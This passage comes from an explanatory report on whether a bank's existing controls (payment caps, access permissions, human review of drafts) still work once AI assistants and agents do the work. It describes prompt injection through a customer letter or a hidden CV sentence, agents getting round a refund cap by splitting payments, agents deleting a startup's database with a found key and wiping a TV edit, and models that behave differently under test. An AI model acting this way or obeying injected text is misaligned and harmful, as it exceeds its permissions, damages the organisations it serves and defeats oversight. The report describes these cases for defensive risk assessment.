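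Four of the five properties also describe employees. A clerk takes instructions in ordinary language, has thoughts that nobody can inspect, does things nobody planned, and acts on the bank's systems. Hsu compares AI with models, software and services, so his list is less useful for judging controls designed for people. He says that treating AI agents like employees, with permissions and management oversight, may be a useful starting point. One of the three approaches he describes is a new framework built for AI, which would still keep elements of the existing ones. COSO goes further in reusing existing frameworks and adapts its internal control framework to generative AI instead of creating a separate one.

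### Controls that work whoever acts

Hsu's most striking example is an AI agent that researches shares, logs into a brokerage account and trades without further human intervention. He says existing frameworks are not fit for its risks. The prompt he quotes comes from a high school student's experiment, which started with $100. If the account didn't allow borrowing or bets that could lose more than the deposit, the student could lose at most $100, however the agent behaved.

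The account balance is a consequence-limiting control: it limits the harm no matter who acts or why. An actor-dependent control, such as a code of conduct, relies on the motives or judgment of the person or system doing the work. A bank can tell the two apart by asking how much harm a worker who ignored every instruction could still do.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested both kinds. In the strict version of their town, software blocked criminal actions before they took effect. It stopped 341 attempts across 18 runs, and no crimes occurred. The design nearly guaranteed this outcome, which is the advantage of a control that doesn't depend on how the agent responds.

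The same rule can be actor-dependent or consequence-limiting, depending on what enforces it. "Never refund more than $200" is actor-dependent if it appears only in the assistant's instructions, because it works only if the model follows it. It becomes consequence-limiting when the payment system rejects larger refunds. David C recommends consequence-limiting safeguards, which constrain a system's actions without relying on a language model.

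The distinction determines which evidence a bank can reuse. If a payment limit worked when employees made the payments, and an engineer confirms that the AI system's payments pass through it, the bank has good reason to expect the limit to keep working. Evidence that a code of conduct worked on employees gives the bank little reason to expect it to work on software.

### Two controls that are hard to classify

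Suppose the invented bank lets its assistant issue refunds, and the payment system rejects any refund above $200. An employee who issues 20 refunds a day can give away at most $4,000, while software that issues 1,000 a day can give away $200,000. The assistant could also exceed the intended limit without intending to cheat. If the system rejects a $2,000 refund, the assistant might send ten $200 refunds to complete the task.

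An employee could do the same, but more slowly and at the risk of dismissal. The cap limits each payment no matter who makes it, but it limited the total only because employees were slow and feared dismissal. A second cap of $5,000 on each day's refunds would limit the total without relying on employees being slow or afraid. Citigroup's London desk had a similar gap, with hard blocks on individual orders but none on their total value.

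A cap on one action may also shift the problem to another. In one run of the simulated town, agents that had used up their allowance of intimidation switched to punching. A bank that caps refunds might need to cap fee waivers and account credits too. Even with a complete set of caps, up to $5,000 a day in refunds could still go to the wrong customers.

Dual sign-off combines both kinds of control. The payment system can refuse to release money until two separate accounts have approved it, and this works whoever the approvers are. But the second approval helps only if each approver judges the payment independently. If one AI agent can use both accounts, the second approval adds nothing. Using two models may also add little, even if they come from different model families. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how often pairs of models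 accepted the same false claim and found that models from different families can share errors. A bank should therefore rate the software's ability to block the payment separately from the approvers' ability to spot a bad one.

### Where AI is easier to control than people

A bank can log everything an AI assistant reads, writes and does, which it could never do for an employee. David C suggests logging in this detail, partly because attackers usually have to refine their methods and their failed attempts may expose them.

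The log can include the model's stated reasons. Okamoto and colleagues classified 6,743 choices that broke the purchasing rule and found that 96% of the explanations mentioned the rule, so someone reading them could have spotted most violations. The share that didn't mention it ranged from 1.6% to 7.4% across models and was highest for two of the more compliant ones. But a log reduces risk only if someone or something acts on it. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues recorded every action in their town without enforcing any rules, crime stayed at about the same level.

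AI is also easier to test. A bank can give a model the same case thousands of times, with no memory of earlier attempts, while an employee would notice the repetition almost immediately. Suppose the invented bank asks its assistant 1,000 times about one customer's early repayment fee and gets 20 wrong answers. The true error rate for that question is probably between about 1% and 3%. The bank knows the correct fee, so software can mark the answers. The bank can then change one sentence in the request and repeat the test. The results may not carry over to normal use if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Okamoto and colleagues set their experiments in a realistic workplace chat to reduce this risk.

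A bank can sometimes undo a change to an AI system, as the legal team in COSO's example did, but this doesn't recall the replies that customers have already received. Some vendors also offer fixed versions of their models. The Journal of Operational Risk paper used one in its pilot so that the model would not change during the test. A fixed version makes it safer to assume that the system will stay as competent as it was when tested, although the requests and source documents can still change.

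These advantages could make an AI system safer than the employees it replaces. But a bank gets them only by setting up the logs, tests and fixed versions, which its existing controls for employees may not include. Once in place, these measures can justify a lower risk rating, but they are not a reason to lower the rating based on the controls the bank already had.

| Control | What it assumes about the worker | What it still does if the assumption fails |
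|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct with penalties | Fears sanctions | Influences the people who deploy and oversee the system |
| Supervisor's evening check of a sample | Works at limited speed; makes mistakes that look like mistakes | Catches errors the supervisor happens to read and recognize |
| Second check by a colleague | Errs independently of the first worker | Delays release until there is a second approval |
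| Annual competence test | Keeps the competence once tested | Shows performance on the day of the test |
| Written rule on who may authorize changes | Can tell an instruction from material being read | Nothing, unless software enforces it |
| Cap on each payment | Works at limited speed; fears sanctions for splitting payments | Limits the size of each payment |
| Cap on total daily payments | None of the six | Limits the total paid out each day |

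## Access controls and permissions

Access controls are among the existing controls most likely to work on an AI system, because a database rejects an unauthorized request whether a person or a program sent it. They can justify a much lower estimate of the risk from some failures, but no reduction for others.

Access control has two steps. Authentication establishes who is making a request, for example by checking a password or a cryptographic key. Authorization then determines what that user may do. Role-based access assigns rights to a job, so every customer service clerk has the same rights. Least privilege is the principle that users should have only the rights their task requires.

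### What these controls stop when the user is an AI agent

Authentication stops an outsider from logging in as a bank's AI assistant, but a fraudster can still influence the assistant by writing to the bank. The assistant logs in with its own valid credentials and then reads the fraudster's letter.

Authentication is even less informative if an AI agent uses an employee's account. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 blog post from the US standards agency, reports that people commonly give agents their own personal and work credentials. The agent can then do anything the employee can do, and the log records its actions as the employee's. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organizations could not clearly distinguish their AI agents' activity from people's. Koch and Wellbrock recommend giving each agent its own identity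 and credentials that the organization can revoke.

Role-based access control blocks actions outside a user's role, but banks design roles for employees who do many different tasks. A clerk might be able to open any customer's account, change an address, refund a fee and send a letter. An AI assistant that drafts letters only needs to read the relevant account and save a draft. If the bank reuses the clerk's role for the assistant, the assistant can do everything the clerk can.

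Least privilege would remove those extra rights. This is easy for an assistant that only drafts replies, because the bank knows in advance what the task involves. It is harder for an agent that receives a broad goal and chooses its own steps. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asks how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need. It also asks how to handle answers that combine data from several sources. A clerk may be allowed to open any single account but not to see a list of every customer who has missed a payment, and an agent could compile that list from records the clerk is allowed to see. NIST put these questions to the public and received more than 600 formal responses to the paper, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo,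 2026).

### Where the discount is sound

Suppose the invented bank gives its assistant read-only access to customer accounts. The assistant can look up a balance or a loan contract and save a draft, but the account system rejects any attempt to move money. Koch and Wellbrock call this kind of assistant a "read-first" agent and treat it as an early step before an organization lets an agent do more.

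The bank estimates that if the assistant could make transfers, wrong or fraudulent ones would cost $50,000 a month. Read-only access removes all of that risk but does not prevent any of the 200 false statements.

| Failure | Inherent risk per month | Effectiveness of read-only access | Residual risk per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or fraudulent transfers | $50,000 | 100% | $0 |
| False statements in replies | $100,000 | 0% | $100,000 |
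| Both | $150,000 | 33% | $100,000 |

The bank can justifiably claim the full $50,000. But if it rated access controls as 90% effective in general and applied that figure to the whole $150,000, it would wrongly expect to lose $15,000 a month from failures that will cost it $100,000.

Access controls can't stop the assistant from making false statements, because it does nothing unauthorized when it makes one. Even when its draft misstates the contract, it had permission to read the contract and write the draft. Khoo and colleagues list the spread of inaccurate information and failures of identity and access management as separate categories of hazard. They credit access controls with limiting unauthorized actions and containing the damage when an agent misbehaves.

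If the bank never intended to let the assistant move money, including transfers in the inherent risk inflates the $50,000 discount without making anything safer, because the residual risk is $100,000 either way.

### The confused deputy

A read-only assistant can still leak what it reads. It can see customer accounts that a fraudster has no right to see, and its replies leave the bank. Suppose a passage in the fraudster's letter leads the assistant to copy another customer's details into its reply. The database would allow the request because the assistant is authorized to read that record, so the only remaining safeguard would be the employee who reviews the draft.

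Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone gets it to use its legitimate access rights on behalf of a person who lacks them. In conventional software, developers can often fix this by making the program check the rights of whoever sent the request. That check is difficult with a language model because the model doesn't reliably separate a bank's instructions from the text of a customer's letter. If the model requests another customer's record, the database can't determine whether the bank's instructions or the letter prompted the request.

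David C explained the difference in December 2025, after noticing that many web security specialists assumed prompt injection was much like SQL injection, which they already knew how to fix. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types part of a command into a form that asks for something harmless, such as a name, and a badly written website passes it to the database, which runs it. Developers prevent this with parameterized queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text, so the database never treats that text as a command.

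Language models have no equivalent of the parameterized query, which keeps a database from treating data as commands. Developers can train a model to prioritize its instructions, or mark outside text as data, but these techniques only make attacks harder. Blocking known attack phrases is even less effective because attackers can keep rewording them. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and warns buyers about any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

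When SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, many websites already relied on databases, and few of those sites had protected themselves. It took a decade of breaches to produce safer defaults. David C fears that companies are now building language models into most of their applications in the same way, but with no complete fix to adopt later.

Access controls may not prevent manipulation when everyone stays within their permissions. In one of David C's examples, a recruiter uses a language model to score job applications, and a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The candidate is allowed to submit a CV, and the system is allowed to read and score it, so even perfectly configured permissions would not prevent the manipulated score.

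For systems that can act through other software, David C measures the potential impact of an injection by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. This is a useful way to rate inherent risk. To rate its assistant, the invented bank would ask how much harm a fraudster could do by reading every account and drafting letters on the bank's behalf. If the assistant had the clerk's full role, the fraudster could also change addresses and refund fees.

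### Two deletions

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of a startup called PocketOS. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent was doing a routine task when it found an access key in the company's code and used it to delete the database and its backups in nine seconds. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, also says it took nine seconds. These accounts come from a developers' blog and a technology news site, not an investigation, but they agree on the main event.

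Anyone who presented the key could delete the database, whatever rights the company had meant the agent to have. NIST's *Back to the Future* describes this as a general weakness of fixed keys, which don't prove who is using them and often give broad access. Developers also often leave them unprotected in files and logs. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited rights may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more rights.

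A developer who found the same key could also have deleted the database. But most developers wouldn't try a stray key on a live system in the middle of a routine task, and one who was tempted might worry about being fired. The company may have been relying on that restraint without realizing it. If so, the agent exposed a weakness that was already present in the company's access controls.

Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes another agent, which apparently didn't need to find a key because someone had given it access to a production server. It reportedly wiped the finished edit of an entire season there. If the report is right, authentication and authorization both worked as configured, since the agent was a valid user with permission to change the files. Neither control checks whether a permitted change is sensible.

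Neither account mentions an attacker. An agent that misjudges what its task requires can do as much damage as one that a fraudster has manipulated, and limiting an agent's permissions reduces the harm in both cases.

### Are these just badly configured permissions?

A security engineer might object that we learn nothing new about AI from such incidents, because someone left a powerful key in the code or gave a program more access than it needed, and the fix is to configure permissions properly.

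Access controls could largely have prevented the lasting damage from the deletions. PocketOS would have kept its database if the key had not allowed deletion, or if the agent had run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to live systems. If the backups had required a separate credential that the agent couldn't reach, PocketOS could have restored the data. The TV production could have let the agent edit copies of the files instead of the originals. None of these measures is new, and a coding agent can do most of its work without the right to delete a live database, so the restrictions would have made the agents only slightly less useful.

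The objection is only partly right about confused deputies. David C recommends that when a language model processes text from someone, its rights should drop to that person's rights. The rule came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. At the hypothetical bank, an assistant processing a customer's letter could open only that customer's account, so a malicious customer could extract only information they were already entitled to see.

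The rule works only if the bank knows who wrote the letter. A fraudster can sign someone else's name, and the assistant would access the victim's account. The bank could reply only to the address on file, or give the assistant account access only when the customer logs in and writes through the bank's app. A strict reading of the rule would allow no account access for ordinary mail.

| Limit on the assistant | What it prevents | What the bank gives up |
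|---|---|---|
| It cannot transfer money | Any transfer by the assistant | Automatic payment of refunds that a reply promises |
| It can open only the writer's account | Leaks of other customers' data to a genuine customer | Drafts that need a second account, such as a guarantor's |
| It can open accounts only for logged-in customers | Leaks to someone who merely signs a customer's name | Drafts about balances and fees in answer to ordinary mail |
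| It cannot open accounts at all | Leaks of account data by the assistant | Most drafts that depend on a customer's own contract |

The burden increases quickly down the table. If 500 of the 10,000 monthly replies need information from a second account, and an employee takes ten minutes to write each one, limiting the assistant to the account of the customer who wrote in would add about 83 hours of work a month, or half a full-time job. Many banks would accept the extra work to keep one customer from obtaining another's details.

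Removing account access altogether could have much larger drawbacks, including more false statements. An assistant that can't open a loan contract can't look up the early repayment fee and may make up a plausible figure instead. If this raised the rate of false statements from 2% to 3%, the assistant would make 300 a month instead of 200, and the inherent risk from false statements would rise by $50,000. Restricting access to reduce the risk of a leak can increase the risk of hallucination, so the bank has to test the assistant again after changing its access.

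Some useful tasks require the combination that the rule forbids. An assistant that screens loan applications has to read what the applicant wrote, and it may also need internal fraud warnings that the applicant must never see. Better configuration can reduce the number of warnings the assistant can read, but as long as it can read any of them, an applicant could write an application that draws them out. The bank can split the work so that the program reading the application never sees the warnings, but this makes the assessment less informed. If the bank doesn't split the work, some risk remains. David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

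### How NIST is adapting its standard controls

Many organizations already use SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security and privacy controls. NIST also publishes baselines, which are selections from the catalog for systems of low, moderate or high impact. It is writing overlays for AI, which adjust a selection of controls to that technology. NIST's page about the project, *COSAiS Use Cases*, describes the existing controls as a common foundation for managing risk to AI with methods similar to those used for any other software. This supports the view that a bank can build on the controls it has.

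The most detailed material is NIST's January outline of the overlay for predictive AI (NIST, 2026), which covers uses such as forecasting equipment failures or screening job candidates. NIST assumes the organization already has the moderate baseline in place and gives 11 sample controls.

| Already in the moderate baseline | Added from elsewhere in the catalog |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | Threat modeling and vulnerability analysis |
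| Baseline configuration | Quality metrics |
| Analysis of the impact of changes | Reuse of threat and vulnerability information |
| Vulnerability scanning | Monitoring for denial-of-service attacks |
| Real-time system monitoring | Prevention of data theft |
| | Detection of unauthorized commands |

NIST keeps the wording of all 11 requirements but changes a setting in one, asking organizations to scan for vulnerabilities when they deploy a system and after significant changes to the model, as well as at intervals based on risk. It also adds guidance on applying each requirement to AI. In the guidance on least privilege, NIST extends the principle to AI agents and suggests giving automated components their own identities instead of shared ones. In the guidance on changes, it warns that a minor configuration change can significantly alter a model's behavior.

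In this sample, an organization keeps all its existing baseline controls and applies them to more things. It also needs six controls that the moderate baseline doesn't include, and NIST lists nearly 50 further candidates, some of them already in the baseline. NIST also asks reviewers whether AI needs controls that the catalog lacks. It does not claim that a bank's moderate baseline proves its AI system is secure.

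The overlays would not justify a lower estimate of the bank's risk from false statements either. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* says they focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. In security, integrity mainly means protection against improper alteration, and a wrong fee in an authorized draft usually involves no such alteration. The most relevant control covers quality metrics and says organizations should not deploy a model until it meets standards they have set. NIST's example metrics cover training data, algorithms and resistance to known attacks, so the bank would have to add a maximum rate of false statements itself.

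In its January guidance, NIST suggests detecting unauthorized commands by checking incoming data for system commands, much as organizations identify SQL injection. That may suit a model that predicts equipment failures from sensor readings, but it would be risky to copy into an overlay for language models. For an assistant that reads letters, it is close to the comparison David C warns against, because an instruction to a language model can be any ordinary sentence.

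NIST planned to publish a first draft overlay by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June. On October 20, 2026, the project's page still listed only the January outline and a 2025 concept paper. By then, the project had replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in its name, as an executive order required. The volume on AI agents is planned as the last of five, and NIST expects to finish the series in 2027. Until then, a bank that deploys an agent must work out for itself how the catalog applies.

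## Human review and hallucination

Access controls don't reduce the hypothetical bank's 200 false statements a month, so its case for a low rating depends on the employees who review the drafts. Human review has removed nearly nine tenths of the serious errors in notes that software transcribed from clinicians' speech. But in the experiment that most resembles the bank's process, researchers put errors into AI-drafted replies to patients, and each error went unnoticed by most of the doctors. How well review works depends largely on what reviewers check, how often they encounter an error and how much time they have.

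### What a reviewer has to do

To catch a draft that wrongly tells a customer she can repay her loan early without a fee, the reviewer has to recognize that the sentence could be wrong, open the customer's contract and check the clause on early repayment. Someone who reads only the draft can judge whether it is clear, polite and consistent with what the bank usually offers, but the false sentence passes all three tests. If most of the bank's loans have no such fee, an experienced reviewer will expect to read that sentence.

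Precise details can make a false statement more convincing. Cronkite News (2025) describes a lawyer's brief in a Social Security appeal that cited three nonexistent cases, each with a case number and the initials of a real federal judge in Arizona. The court found problems with 12 of the brief's 19 citations.

Different errors need different checks. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) lists what catches each kind of mistake in a legal brief. A bank's replies can contain similar mistakes.

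| Mistake in a legal brief | What catches it | Similar mistake in a bank's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A case that does not exist | Looking up the citation | An account type the bank does not offer |
| A real case that does not support the argument | Reading the case carefully | A real contract clause that the reply misstates |
| A real case that a later court overturned | A citator, which tracks how later decisions affect a case | A fee from an old price list |
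| A concession that hurts the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | A waiver the bank had no reason to offer |

Software can do the simplest of these checks. Free Law Project, the nonprofit that published Hicks's article, offers a tool that compares the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in its database and flags any it can't find. The tool can't check whether a real case supports the argument. A bank could use software to compare every fee in a draft with the customer's record, leaving reviewers more time for statements that need interpretation.

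A link to a source helps only if the reviewer reads the source. Many AI tools retrieve documents and cite them in their answers, which reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools of this kind. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "legitimacy laundering" for cases where a retrieved document makes a claim look authoritative even though the document doesn't support it. A reviewer who sees a reference to clause 14 and approves the draft without reading the clause hasn't checked whether it supports the draft.

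### Experiments on automation bias

Reviewers often accept a machine's answer without checking it, even when they could. Researchers first described this tendency, called automation bias, in aviation and later documented it in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. Most of the relevant experiments are in medicine, because researchers can give doctors cases with known answers.

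In 2025, a randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional references. Half the physicians got the model's original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

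Physicians given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Using the model was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the wrong recommendations cut the share of correct diagnoses on the other three from about 90% to about 62%.

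But the trial compared bad advice with good advice, so some of the gap reflects help that the group with bad advice didn't get. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulation, with 223 health professionals, that had a better baseline. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than their baseline. The Pakistani trial does show that 20 hours of training was not enough, but it had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

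Professional experience seems to help. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
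|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still misread most of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, those with more training were also much less susceptible. A bank that has junior staff review AI drafts to free senior staff for other work may be choosing the reviewers most likely to defer to the AI.

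Biro and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the invented bank's process. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians corrected them before "sending" the replies. For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to fix it adequately, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

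The physicians caught each error 25% to 35% of the time. If the bank's reviewers did no better, 130 to 150 of its 200 false statements would reach customers each month, at a cost of $65,000 to $75,000 instead of the $10,000 it expects. The experiment included only four errors and 20 physicians, too few to establish a general catch rate, and a medical error may be harder to spot than a wrong fee. But the physicians were qualified and doing a familiar task, and their catch rates were still far below 90%.

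*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify independently, and that showing them the machine's reasons doesn't reliably help. A bank can make checking easier by displaying the relevant contract clause beside the draft. Another problem arises when a model argues for its answer after a reviewer questions it.

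### Rare errors are easier to miss

Errors were common in these experiments. Biro and colleagues put them in 22% of their drafts, while only 2% of the invented bank's drafts contain a material false statement. The difference matters because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it in radiology and airport baggage screening.

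*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed an average of 51.1% of those images. In a similar experiment where 25%, 50% or 75% of the images were cancerous, students missed a smaller share as the proportion rose. They knew the proportion in advance and were more inclined to answer "non-cancerous" when cancerous cells were rare.

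Unlike these students, a bank reviewer can look up the answer, and the contract usually makes the fee clear. The rarity of errors probably causes misses earlier, by making the reviewer less likely to open the contract. Three reviewers sharing 500 drafts a day would each see about 170, of which three or four contain a material false statement. A reviewer who has just opened 50 contracts and found every draft correct may reasonably expect the next draft to be correct.

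Feedback can partly correct this. Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete to label medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the unlabeled images. These were mixed with feedback images, which had known answers, and participants learned immediately whether they had labeled those correctly. When 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, individual participants missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the unlabeled images. When the researchers raised the share to 50%, participants missed fewer but gave more false alarms. A bank could try this by adding drafts with known errors to the queue and immediately telling reviewers which errors they had missed.

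The prevalence effect also means that reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors when the model improves. Suppose the bank installs a better model that makes false statements in 0.5% of drafts, or 50 a month, and the reviewers' catch rate falls from 60% to 40% because errors are rarer. The number of false statements that reach customers still falls, from 80 a month to 30, but a bank that assumed its reviewers were still catching 60% would expect only 20.

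### Where review worked

The most favorable result comes from notes produced by speech recognition software. Human review reduced clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare. This reduction of about 88% is close to the invented bank's rating of 90%.

Several differences probably explain why review worked so much better here than in the experiment by Biro and colleagues. Serious errors were so common that a reviewer had reason to expect one in any note. Speech recognition errors also tend to be easy to notice, because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. Clinicians who edit notes of their own consultations can also compare the text with what they remember. A bank employee who reviews a fluent letter to a customer they have never met has none of these advantages.

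Even clinicians with those advantages find omissions hard to spot. In one simulation cited in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note, while the invented bank allows three minutes per reply.

There is also evidence that professionals don't simply approve whatever a machine drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York City and found that they used only 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies available to them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in other live pilots also used few drafts, and edited nearly all of those they used.

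This makes it unlikely that clinicians in those hospitals rubber-stamped the drafts wholesale, but it doesn't measure how many false statements they caught. A doctor may discard a draft because it is too long, or shorten it without checking the dosage it mentions. Doctors could also ignore the drafts and write their own replies. The invented bank installed its assistant to save that work, so its reviewers may feel more pressure to use the drafts.

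Clinicians' own accounts don't settle the question either, because clinicians can report only the errors they notice. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British family doctors, 44% of the 141 who used AI to write up consultations said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documents.

Reviewers can also introduce errors into a correct draft. According to Medical Economics, a trade publication for doctors, people have a well-documented tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than their own judgment, and this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. The publication also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than medical AI alone.

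The invented bank should therefore subtract the errors its reviewers introduce from the ones they catch. Suppose they catch 60% of the 200 false statements but also add a false statement to 0.5% of the 9,800 correct drafts. They remove 120 errors and add 49, so 129 reach customers. Despite the 60% catch rate, review reduces the number of false statements by only about 36%.

### Errors that reached courts and a government

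A lawyer who signs a court filing is its human reviewer and has strong reasons to check it, since judges can fine the lawyer or refer them for discipline. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions involving AI hallucinations. By November 23, 2026, it contained 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involved people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involved licensed lawyers. Pfefferkorn, a scholar at Stanford, noted that such filings continued despite court orders on the use of AI, formal ethics opinions and courses for lawyers.

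Those lawyers only needed to look up each citation to find that a case did not exist. The check takes little skill, and their careers could depend on it. So the database is good evidence that a duty to review, even one backed by penalties, doesn't ensure that people do it.

Charlotin's database is much weaker evidence about how often review fails. Nobody knows how many invented citations lawyers removed before filing, and courts receive far more documents than the database contains cases. Charlotin concludes that hallucinations are not a major problem in court filings. His count also excludes errors that no court noticed. He records misrepresented cases as well as invented ones, and a British tribunal decision from November 2025 involved one invented case and four misrepresented ones. Courts probably miss more of the misrepresentations, because someone has to read the case to find them.

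Robert reports that cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 logged so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, most of the improvement comes from lower inherent risk, and lawyers may be checking no more carefully than before. Similarly, a bank whose complaints fall after a model upgrade should be cautious about crediting its reviewers.

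Large firms with established quality processes have made the same kind of mistake. Deloitte's Australian firm wrote a report for the government on an IT system that automates welfare penalties. The published version cited nonexistent academic papers and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, as Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune. According to CFO Dive, Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000, roughly 22% of the contract's original value of about A$440,000.

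The government department said the substance of the report stood, and Deloitte supplied a corrected version. The public record doesn't show who reviewed the original or how, so it is unclear whether the reviewers failed to check the references or nobody was assigned to check them. Whatever checks Deloitte and the department made before publication didn't catch the invented papers, though searching for each title would have shown that they didn't exist.

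### When output grows faster than review

The best evidence of what happens to review when AI increases output comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A colleague normally reviews each pull request, a proposed change to the code, before it goes into the product.

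| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. This is what one would expect if reviewers could carefully review only a fixed number of pull requests and gave the extra ones a lighter check, though an approval without comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code.

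Code quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is the strongest evidence against the assumption that lighter human review lets many more errors through. Automated reviewers may have caught the errors people no longer looked for, or people may have skipped the changes that least needed review.

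He and colleagues call these measures coarse. Counting reverts misses defects that nobody has found yet, and the number of reverts per developer rose, though more slowly than output. Errors in software are also often easier to notice than errors in letters. A faulty change often fails an automated test or causes a visible malfunction, and the company can then undo it. If a bank's letter wrongly tells a customer that early repayment is free, nothing malfunctions, and she may discover the error only when she pays the fee.

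Human review doesn't necessarily decline when AI writes code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organizations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for it.

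The invented bank faces the same pressure if it expands its assistant from 10,000 to 50,000 replies a month and keeps the same three reviewers. The time they can spend on each reply in their 500 hours falls from three minutes to 36 seconds, which is barely enough to open a contract. At the same 2% error rate, the drafts contain 1,000 false statements. We assume that the reviewers caught 60% of false statements before the expansion and catch 40% after it, because no study has measured how much detection falls when a bank's reviewers work faster.

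| | 10,000 replies, 60% caught | 50,000 replies, 60% caught | 50,000 replies, 40% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements in drafts | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| False statements that reach customers | 80 | 400 | 600 |
| Monthly loss | $40,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |

Output grows fivefold, but the number of false statements that reach customers grows 7.5-fold, from 80 to 600. Even if the reviewers kept catching 60% of false statements, 400 would still reach them. So a control's rating can stay accurate while the monthly loss rises from $40,000 to $200,000.

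To restore three minutes per reply, the bank would need another 2,000 hours of work a month, or about 12 more employees. If that raised the catch rate back to 60%, it would prevent 200 false statements and save $100,000 a month, so the extra staff would pay for themselves only if they cost less than $50 an hour.

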